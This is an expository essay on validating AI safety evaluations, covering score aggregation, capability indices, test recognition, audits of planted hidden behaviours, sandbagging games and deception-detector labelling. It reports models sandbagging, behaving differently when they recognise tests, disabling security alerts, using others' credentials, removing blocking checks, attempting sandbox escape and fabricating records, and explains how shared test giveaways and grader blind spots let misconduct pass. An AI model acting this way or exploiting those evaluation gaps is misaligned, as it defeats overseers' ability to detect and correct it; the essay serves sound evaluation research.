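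When a battery covers several properties, its users often average the scores. A system that scored 98 for refusing harmful requests, 97 for honest reporting and 45 for staying within its permissions would have the same average as one that scored 80 on all three. Averaging is reasonable if a strength makes up for a weakness, as it might for someone who wants the most work done per dollar. But honest reports don't undo an attack on somebody else's server. A minimum score of 70 on each test would reject the first system and accept the second.

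The more minimum standards a system must meet, the more likely it is to fail one by bad luck. A system that truly meets ten standards, but has an independent 5% chance of failing each by bad luck, will fail at least one 40% of the time. A developer might then lower the standards until its models pass, which defeats their purpose. Repeating a failed test is better, provided the developer repeats borderline passes too.

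A profile reports each score separately. OpenAI's agents, for instance, were much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them, and an average over both jobs would not help a manager decide which one to hand over.

Profiles can also expose a system that fails on purpose. Suppose models' scores on ordinary biology and on weapons-related biology correlate at 0.9. A model two standard deviations above average on the ordinary test should be about 1.8 above average on the other, with a typical error of 0.44. If it scores only 0.5 above average, it is about three typical errors below the prediction, though that score would not look suspicious by itself. Safeguards or filtered training data could also cause the mismatch, so it justifies investigation but doesn't prove that the model failed on purpose. This check would miss a model that underperformed evenly on both tests.

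### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Capability tests are hard to combine because most models have scores on only some of them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A plain average would favour models whose developers reported scores only on easy tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from their method, which borrows from the statistics of school exams. It estimates how capable the models are and how difficult the tests are at the same time:

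expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. The software estimates the capabilities and difficulties by searching for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores.

Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the old test, model B scores 50% on the new one, and model C scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. By the formula, A is level with the old test's difficulty and C is 10 points above it, so C is 10 points above A. B is level with the new test's difficulty and C is 10 points below it, so B is 10 points above C and 20 points above A. This comparison depends entirely on C, so if C had trained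 on the old test's answers, B's lead over A would be wrong too.

Slopes vary a lot. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its level and worse at separating the rest, which all score near 0% or 100%. For the same reason, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

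The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a 20-point gap is as large as the gap between those two models. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Each model now gets a range of plausible values, published as a 90% interval, for its position relative to the two anchors, which have no uncertainty because their scores are fixed.

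The estimates are probably least reliable at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

### Does the index do better than a single test?

Ho and colleagues come close to a direct comparison. To predict METR's time horizons, they fitted a line from each model's estimated capability to the logarithm of its horizon. They used about 60% of the models to fit the line and the rest to check it. They measured success by R², the share of variation in the new cases that the predictions account for.

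| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Combined capability estimate | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond alone | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| FrontierMath alone | 0.97 |

The combined estimate comfortably beat most single tests. SWE-Bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and LiveBench did worse than predicting the average horizon for every model. Six benchmarks did better than the combined estimate, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But each of the six covered at most 13 of METR's models, about half as many as the combined estimate, and a line can fit so few points very well by luck.

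The systems weren't quite the same for each predictor, so the size of the gain is uncertain. GPQA Diamond alone provided most of the predictive power, as expected if a general capability factor drives most scores. METR's tasks are also tests with checkable answers, so the result shows that many benchmarks together predict more tests of this kind better than a single benchmark usually does. It doesn't show how much better a battery would predict performance in an ordinary job, and it isn't evidence about safety.

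### What one number leaves out

A single number leaves out specialisation. Ho and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which models scored higher or lower than the formula predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Two models with the same index could therefore differ on the task a buyer cares about. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which help if the buyer's task is in one of those fields.

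A single scale of difficulty also cannot fit both people and models, because some puzzles are trivial for people and hard for models, while some knowledge tests are the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four skills per test-taker, using the same benchmarks together with human results. This means estimating more quantities from the same sparse table, and someone still has to work out what each axis means.

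The order of models on an index is more trustworthy than the distances between their scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a higher score is decent evidence of a better model, but that a small increase in score could reflect a very large gain in capability or almost none. If so, an index can rank two models without showing whether progress is speeding up.

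METR's time horizon is measured in hours, a real unit. It bases a task's difficulty on how long people need, whereas Epoch AI estimates difficulty from how models perform. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

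### What makes a whole battery fail together

A shared cause of error limits an average as well as a count of passes. If every pair of tests has errors that correlate at r, an average over n equally noisy tests is only as precise as an average over this many independent ones:

equivalent independent tests = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 41 tests have a correlation of 0.3, the tests together provide about as much information as 3.2 independent tests. A thousand such tests would raise that to 3.3. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure the correlation between errors without knowing the models' true capabilities. But they show how a long list of benchmarks can provide less evidence than its length suggests.

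Adding tasks reduces random error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) narrowed its intervals by enlarging the set from 170 tasks to 228, but the larger set couldn't remove an error shared by all 228.

Task format is one source of such errors. METR's original tasks are scored automatically, which Naam describes as a selection bias because it favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Transformer also quotes METR as acknowledging that few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource or penalise mistakes. A model that is good at tidy tasks and bad at messy ones will look strong on all of these tests.

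The same doubt applies when several measures agree. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress mostly use tasks with easily checked answers. Progress did not speed up on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2 and might have missed a change. Still, three measures that share a format and a training method shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Tasks that call for judgement, which METR added in November, are a better complement. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

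Tests can also share errors because they share a grader. If one language model marks every test in a battery, any misconduct it fails to recognise will be missed in all of them. Kim and colleagues found that graders favour models from their own company or family. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for a related bias by labelling transcripts as its own or another model's, and found that the label made little difference. This is some evidence against favouritism, but a fair grader can still fail to recognise the same misconduct as the model it grades.

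Adding human reviewers helps catch cases an automated grader misses only if they read material it didn't flag. For the same system card, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate failure. Researchers then reviewed those it flagged and found no explicit sandbagging. This arrangement removes false alarms very well, but the researchers didn't have to read the transcripts the grader passed, so their review couldn't find any cases it had missed. Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could go undetected if the tested model didn't write about it.

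### Test recognition

The most serious shared cause of error in safety tests is *test recognition*, a model's ability to tell that someone is evaluating it. A model that recognises tests and behaves well on them can pass any number of them, however it behaves elsewhere.

Suppose an unsafe system recognises half of the tests of a certain kind. It never fails the ones it recognises, and it fails the others 80% of the time, so each test catches it 40% of the time. If it recognises each test independently of the others, three tests catch it 78% of the time and ten catch it 99% of the time. But the tests may all contain the same giveaway, such as an odd style of simulated email, so that half of such systems recognise every test and the other half recognise none. Ten tests then catch 50% of such systems, the same as three.

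Counting how often a model mentions being in a test is the easiest way to measure whether it recognizes tests, but a poor one. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. But when the institute asked the models directly, Opus 4.6 was better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic's other analyses also indicated that it could often tell without saying so. The count of mentions alone would therefore have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

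The number of tests a model passes can also depend on whether it recognizes them as tests. Apollo Research saw so many mentions of being tested from Opus 4.6 that it couldn't reach a formal assessment in the time available. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said it was becoming harder to distinguish an aligned model from one that merely responds to the test. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thought the result less alarming, because test set-ups share language and components that any good reader of text would learn to spot. His point about motive is fair, but the shared components make the statistical problem worse because they cause tests to fail together.

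To find out whether recognising a test also changes a model's behaviour, researchers can try to suppress the recognition. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that accompanies the thought of being tested, Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Its other behaviour changed little. The simplest explanation is that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it is. Another is that wondering whether a request is a test helps the model recognise misuse, which would also help with real users. Suppression seemed to reduce the model's written mentions of tests more than its private recognition of them, so the full effect of recognition could be larger.

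A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave better in it. In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about the test's purpose help explain the gap. For example, a model might think a warning is an obstacle that the testers want it to overcome. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by assuming that every model behaves a little worse in real use.

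Models that did better on OpenAI's test still tended to do better in real use. As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, the models' ranking changed less than their absolute rates. The ranking is enough to choose the safer of two models, but we need the absolute rate to claim that a model ignores fewer than one warning in a thousand.

Better tests help only temporarily, because newer models detect inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted. OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. If every test in a battery uses the same simulator, a single new model release may make them all ineffective.

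### Methods that err for different reasons

Because more tests of one kind can't remove a shared error, the useful additions are methods with different weaknesses. OpenAI's post describes three.

*Fixed tests* put each new model through the same tasks. OpenAI's tests check whether agents get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions, carry out unauthorised requests from other agents or break the company's rules of conduct. Keeping the tasks fixed lets evaluators compare models and notice when an old fault returns. But the tests target faults that OpenAI already knows about, and models can recognise the tests.

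*Production observation* means monitoring models during training and real work. It can reveal faults that no one would have thought to test for. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat program Slack, applied the instruction to security notifications and disabled the alerts. But the method has considerable limits. Users and tasks change, which makes models hard to compare, and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. Monitors miss some failures, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. OpenAI's researchers also use models differently from its customers.

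In *adversarial auditing*, other AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for situations in which the model misbehaves, changing the task and trying again after each response. These audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to break out of a restricted environment to recover lost data. In one type of case, the model invented replacement records without telling the user. Audits are suited to failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. But because they search for the worst case, they can't measure how often it would occur in normal use. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into new fixed tests, which can measure that frequency.

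OpenAI also replays real conversations with new models, using another language model to simulate the responses of software tools. This combines realistic tasks with a fair comparison. However, mistakes in the simulated responses can again allow models to recognize that they are being tested.

OpenAI argues that the approaches together are stronger evidence than any one of them, but doesn't quantify the gain. Comparing the approaches' weaknesses shows where the gain should come from.

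| Cause of a missed failure | Fixed tests | Production observation | Adversarial auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the test | Vulnerable | Mostly protected | Vulnerable |
| Nobody anticipated the failure | Vulnerable | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| The failure is very rare | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Can provoke it |
| The grader or monitor doesn't recognise misconduct | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

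Each of the first three causes is covered by at least one method, but the last is covered by none. OpenAI has already encountered this last cause, when its monitors missed most of GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance on safety research.

Such a gap weakens the evidence from a clean result. If each method again has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the methods miss unsafe systems independently, a clean result on all three divides the odds that a system is unsafe by 91. If instead 5% of unsafe systems misbehave in a way that no grader recognises, while each method's overall sensitivity stays at 80%, a clean result divides the odds by only about 14. A fourth method with the same grader would also miss that 5%. People could catch some of these systems by reading a random sample of transcripts, including ones that no grader flagged.

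## How are markers and batteries validated?

The error rates in the battery examples were invented, but an evaluator using a real marker has to measure its error rates. The easiest check is whether different tests of the same property agree. Testing the marker on models deliberately given the property provides stronger evidence, especially if the marker's designers never used models of that kind. The most convincing check compares a test's results with what models do in real use.

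### Do tests of one property agree?

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to find out whether tests agree because they measure the same property or because they use the same method. Researchers measure several properties, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. They can then check convergent and discriminant validity together. Two tests of one property that use different methods should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of another property that shares its method.

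Suppose evaluators want to measure honest reporting and staying within permissions. They score every model on both in simulated tasks, then have people score both again by reviewing the models' real work. Each model gets four scores, which form six pairs. The table gives the correlations for two invented batteries.

| Pair of scores | Battery A | Battery B |
|---|---|---|
| Same property, different methods | 0.70 | 0.30 |
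| Different properties, same method | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Different properties, different methods | 0.21 | 0.15 |

A simple model helps to interpret these numbers:

score = effect of the property + effect of the method + noise

The first row equals the share of the variation that comes from the property, and the second row minus the third equals the share that comes from the method. Both calculations assume that the three parts are unrelated to one another, that the two methods' effects are unrelated, and that each part accounts for the same share of the variation in all four scores. Under these assumptions, the property accounts for 70% of the variation in battery A and 30% in battery B, while the method accounts for 20% in A and 60% in B.

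Someone who ran only the simulated tasks in battery B would see a correlation of 0.75 and might conclude that honest models also respect their permissions. Most of that correlation comes from the simulator, perhaps because some models recognise it and behave better in everything they do there.

Real safety tests can fail this check. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute each tested whether models attack targets outside their task, and their tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. At least one of the tests must depend heavily on something other than a model's general tendency to stay within limits.

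Good agreement is still fairly weak evidence. If one language model grades both the simulated tasks and the real work, its blind spots will raise the correlations in the first row. The matrix also can't show what the tests have in common. Two tests of "honesty" might agree because both measure how well a model guesses what graders like.

### Predicting the pattern in advance

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should write down how an ability relates to other abilities and to particular tasks before they build a test for it. Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of relations a *nomological network* and held that an ability's place in it gives the ability's name its meaning.

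Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example, with a network taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In that theory, reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence, solving a syllogism and planning several steps ahead, and it correlates with other broad abilities, including working memory and processing speed. A "reasoning" benchmark of only number sequences would leave out much of the ability. A benchmark whose scores didn't correlate with working memory would also be suspect, because the theory predicts that they should.

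A prediction may fail because the test or the theory is wrong. This is a serious problem for AI models, because Ilić and Gignac couldn't get an acceptable fit when they applied categories from human psychology. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate differently to a model's other abilities than to a person's. The argument for starting with the human theory is that people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person. AI researchers also have a practical advantage, since they can give hundreds of tests to one model much more easily than to one person.

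On a stricter account, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because the internal mechanisms researchers have found are mostly for narrow behaviours such as addition. That objection is weaker for some safety markers. OpenAI made GPT-4o misaligned by strengthening its "toxic persona" feature, which is the kind of causal evidence Borsboom asks for, although only for one model.

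### Is the test valid, or only a use of it?

On a rival view, it makes no sense to call a test valid in general, because validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of its scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this view to benchmarks and set out a procedure:

1. State exactly what the score is supposed to show.
2. List the conditions that would make this inference sound.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
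4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, then check it again.

A developer might want to release a model without a separate filter because the model refused 98% of harmful requests in a test. The score justifies this only if the test's requests resemble real ones, the grader notices partial help, and users can't get harmful help by asking repeatedly. If evidence shows that they can, the score supports a conclusion only about single requests. That isn't enough to justify dropping the filter, though the score might still justify choosing this model over one that refused 60%.

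Freiesleben objects that this approach does little to clarify what "reasoning" or "honesty" means. But Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the accounts as complementary, and for markers they are, because a network of predictions helps establish what a test measures and the four steps establish whether that is enough for the decision at hand.

### Searching for a planted property

Researchers can't calculate a test's sensitivity or false positive rate from its agreement with other tests, because they don't know which of the tested models have the property. They get around this by building model organisms. In a *blind auditing exercise*, one team plants a property in some models and another team looks for it without knowing which models have it.

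The largest collection is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

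An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it questioned the model and then submitted ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
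| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

Some of the extra tools made the agent perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence in a separate test and still not help the agent. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't pick out the signal, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. Validating a detector on its own therefore doesn't validate the audit that includes it.

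The success rate also depended on how the team had planted the behaviour. For models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the training against confessing was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. For models trained on conversations, the tool's advantage over ordinary chat was much smaller, and it largely disappeared when the training against confessing was stronger. So no single sensitivity figure describes the audit, and a behaviour that arose by accident during ordinary training might be easier or harder to find than any of these planted ones.

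All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so these figures don't include a false positive rate. An agent that must always submit ten guesses would wrongly attribute ten hidden behaviors to a harmless model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors (the blue team) had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' activations.

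It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three harmless ones. Labeling every model harmless would have got three right. But five models are too few to conclude that the methods are worse than guessing, since coin flips would get at most one right almost a fifth of the time.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example from a test restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test, which exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The training is still useful to a developer that only needs to know how capable a model is, because it removes the underperformance whether or not anyone can prove it was there.

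Taylor and colleagues warn that their model organisms may be harder or easier cases than real sandbaggers. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about it in writing, which makes them harder to catch. But a password-locked model may recover its skills more easily than one that underperforms strategically.

### Does the organism have the property?

A test on known cases depends on how accurately those cases are labelled. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 AuditBench organisms, with the ordinary model Qwen3-14B as the control. To pass, an organism had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and to show it more often than the control by at least 20 percentage points after allowing for chance. Only 7 of the 13 passed.

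If the other six lacked their behaviours entirely, a perfect auditor would find 7 of the 13 and appear to miss almost half. That is the extreme case, because an organism could fail this check and still have a weak form of the behaviour.

Deception is much harder to label than flattery. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They describe three other things that can look the same in a transcript.

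The false statement may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without any view about what they believe, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be doing something similar. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to call.

The model may also be role-playing. One popular honesty test casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own ramrod-straight posture, and it probably wasn't trying to fool anyone.

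Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say anything else. If Gemini had come to believe this, it was sincere when it falsely said it was Qwen.

Wrong labels distort a detector's measured sensitivity. If a detector treats mislabelled cases as it treats honest statements, then:

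measured sensitivity = share of real lies × true sensitivity + (1 − share of real lies) × false positive rate

Suppose a detector catches 95% of real lies and flags 1% of honest statements, but only 60% of the "lies" in the test are real. Its measured sensitivity will be about 57%, and its developers might abandon an accurate tool. Conversely, a detector that responds only to reflexes could do well on a test full of them and miss every strategic lie.

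Asking a model whether it has a hidden objective doesn't settle whether it does. Cooney and colleagues put yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its answers falsely confirmed hidden goals, training in concealment and gaming of evaluations on 17% to 27% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Even if every model with a hidden goal admitted it, a confession would have a likelihood ratio of only about 4 to 6 at that false positive rate. Denials are also hard to interpret, because a model organism built on a model whose self-reports are this unreliable may deny a hidden goal by mistake rather than to conceal it.

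Llama 3.3 70B is also the most widely used base for open model organisms, including the main AuditBench models and the sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' game. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For three families, the creators had checked only that the model behaved as intended, which was enough for their purpose of testing whether auditors could find the behaviour.

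### The circularity of proving a lie

To prove that an organism is lying, its creators have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. A lie-detection test can therefore include only organisms whose lies some method can already detect, and a detector may do worse on lies that no method can yet reveal.

Cooney and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by checking for the belief in the organisms' written reasoning, which most of their detectors didn't use. Because training had shaped the reasoning too, the team also used new tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it, such as translating into French, which has gendered forms. The organisms with a secret belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 27B, and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Those that hid their mathematical ability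 reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

These results are decent evidence that the beliefs extend beyond the training examples. The circularity remains, however, because every organism reveals its belief somewhere. Nobody knows whether making a lie detectable by one method also makes it easier to detect by others.

Smith and colleagues no longer think fine-tuning would avoid the problem. They had hoped it would because researchers would know which belief they had put in, but training doesn't always implant the intended belief, and checking whether it did requires the same methods as for any other model. They see more promise in models that act as well as talk, because an action can contradict a statement. A coding agent that reports no access to a file it has just opened is easier to label than a chatbot that contradicts itself.

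The circularity applies only if the target property is a belief. The rules of the sandbagging game required a sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it, which proves that the model had the ability, whatever it believed. Detectors of hidden ability or harmful behaviour are therefore easier to validate than detectors of lies.

### Leaving out whole families

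A marker can work perfectly on known cases because it relies on something peculiar to them. Researchers usually guard against this by keeping some cases out of development and using them only for the final test, but the result depends on which cases they leave out. Leaving out a random tenth of the questions tests whether the marker works on similar questions, while leaving out a whole type of test reveals whether it relied on a template. Deception probes that did well on new examples from one dataset were no better than guessing, on average, when a replication tested them on another dataset.

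Researchers who want to use a marker on a new developer's system should choose its threshold without any models from at least one developer, then test it on those models. They should report the result for each model family separately, because a marker can have a good average and still fail completely on one family. Models from different companies may not be independent, since one company may have trained its model on another's outputs.

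This matters because related cases make a sample look larger than it is. If a marker's sensitivity is s, its chance of catching all of n independent organisms is sⁿ. The lowest sensitivity that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

Detecting all 13 of 13 independent organisms supports only the claim that a marker's sensitivity is above about 79%, using a one-sided 95% bound. A marker that misses a fifth of all cases would still detect all 13 about one time in twenty.

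| Independent organisms, all caught | Sensitivity is at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 13 | 79% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Cooney and colleagues have 13 model organisms, but these cover seven kinds of hidden behaviour and two closely related base models. If a detector caught all 13, counting them as seven independent cases would give a lower bound of 65% on its detection rate. If detection depended entirely on the base model, there would be only two independent cases, and the lower bound would be 22%.

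Similarly, a marker that flags none of 13 independent harmless models could still have a false positive rate of up to 21%. Combining the two limits gives a likelihood ratio of about 4, so a flag would raise a 1% probability that a model is harmful to about 4%. The marker may be much more accurate than that, but 26 correct classifications aren't enough to show it.

Even 59 independent organisms would represent only the kinds of deception researchers know how to build. Cooney and colleagues add that a small red team can't match the pressure a large developer's training puts on a model. A capable model might also recognise that someone is evaluating a lie detector and tell obvious lies during the test, saving the subtle ones for later.

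### Comparing tests with real use

Tests are meant to predict what a model will do in real use, so the most direct way to check them is to compare the two. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) gave six models long tasks in which agents come across warnings, then looked for comparable situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. From this comparison, OpenAI found that models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests.

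The gap appeared in all six models and ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models also wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did this in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen counts against the obvious explanation, that recognising a test makes these models behave worse. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Success shifted substantially when they were told what the evaluation measured, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong.

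The models' guesses about the test's purpose fit this result. According to Infobae, models that recognized that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, while those that mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded in 22.8%. The overall rate was 46.1%. A model that takes a warning for an attacker's trick will treat ignoring it as the safe choice.

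The test still helped OpenAI compare models, but the size of the gaps limits trust in its ranking. Suppose one model respects 80% of warnings in real use and another 60%. If the better model has the largest gap that Hsu and Arnesen found and the other has the smallest, they would score about 43% and 50% in the test, which reverses their order. Six models are also a small sample, and the test cases only approximately match real ones.

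Replaying real conversations can predict changes in a model's behaviour better than challenging prompts do. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports on 13 categories of behaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of more than 1.5 with a new model. Replays run before the release predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. A set of deliberately challenging prompts got 7 right, about as many as guessing would. Challenging prompts are still useful for finding out whether a model can fail at all, but a rise in failures on them was a poor predictor of a rise in real use.

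This kind of validation works only for behaviour that is common enough to be counted. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, or has never occurred, evaluators have nothing to compare a test with. For the most serious dangers, they have to rely on model organisms, whose labels are uncertain.

### Repeating the work for each generation

A marker's error rates describe the models researchers tested, and the causes of error may change in a new generation. For example, OpenAI found that metagaming increased during the reinforcement learning of o3 and newer models, so a marker could work on a model early in training and fail on the finished version.

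The way people use models also changes. OpenAI tried to predict its models' behaviour in real use from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that are now two to three years old. The conversations were still a rough guide, but the predictions were worst where use had changed most, especially for technical work and tasks a model carries out as an agent.

Known cases also go out of date. Cooney and colleagues cite an Artificial Analysis ranking that now places Llama 3.3 70B below a model with 2 billion parameters in capability. A detector that works on model organisms built from Llama 3.3 70B may never have been tested on a model that can plan a lie and keep it consistent.

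Revalidating a marker means building organisms from the new model, measuring false positives on its ordinary version, and comparing the test results with real use after release. A developer can do the first two before release, but there are only a few base models in a new generation, far fewer than 59 independent cases. Most of the confidence in a marker therefore has to come from older models and an argument for why the new one resembles them.

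## When is one marker enough for a decision?

Few markers for AI systems have well-measured error rates, but developers and regulators still have to decide which systems to test, restrict or release. How reliable a marker needs to be depends on the decision. Wrongly flagging a harmless model is a minor problem if its developer only has to send a notification, but a serious one if the flag keeps the model off the market.

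### The cost of each error

Let p be the probability that a system has the target property. Acting on a system that lacks the property costs F (a false alarm), and failing to act on one that has it costs M (a miss). The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff for restricting a model is a 50% probability that it is dangerous. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, the cutoff is 0.1%. Two people who agree on the probability that a model is dangerous can therefore disagree about whether to restrict it, because they weigh the two errors differently.

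A marker matters to a decision only if it can move the probability that the system belongs to the class across the cutoff for acting. With a base rate of 2% and a cutoff of 10%, a positive result needs a likelihood ratio of at least 5.4 to justify acting.

### A filter followed by a battery

Suppose 10 of 500 systems have a dangerous capability. A cheap marker with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 20% flags, on average, 9.5 of the 10 dangerous systems and 98 of the 490 harmless ones, or about 108 in total. A flagged system has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. A regulator then gives the flagged systems a battery of tests with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If the battery's errors are independent of the marker's, it finds 8 or 9 of the dangerous systems on average and raises about 5 false alarms.

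To compare this with other procedures, suppose that running the battery on one system costs $1 million, restricting a harmless system costs $100 million, and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted costs $900 million. Restricting a system then has the lower expected cost if the probability that it is dangerous is above 10%.

| Procedure | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems restricted | Batteries run | Total cost |
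|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | $9.00 billion |
| Restrict every flagged system | 0.5 | 98 | 0 | $10.25 billion |
| Run the battery on flagged systems | 1.5 | 4.9 | 108 | $1.90 billion |
| Run the battery on all 500 | 1 | 24.5 | 500 | $3.85 billion |

Restricting systems because of the marker alone is worse than doing nothing, but a regulator who uses the marker to decide which systems get the test battery halves the cost of testing.

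The marker is also enough to clear a system here. An unflagged system has about a 0.13% chance of being dangerous, and a positive result on the battery would raise that only to about 2%, still below the cutoff, so no test result could change the decision. If a miss cost more than about $5.2 billion, however, testing all 500 systems would be cheaper.

One marker can also be enough to restrict a system. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 200, such as breaking into a secured test network unaided, would raise the 2% base rate to 80%. A clean result on the battery afterwards would lower that only to 30%. One marker is enough when no further test the regulator can afford would change its decision.

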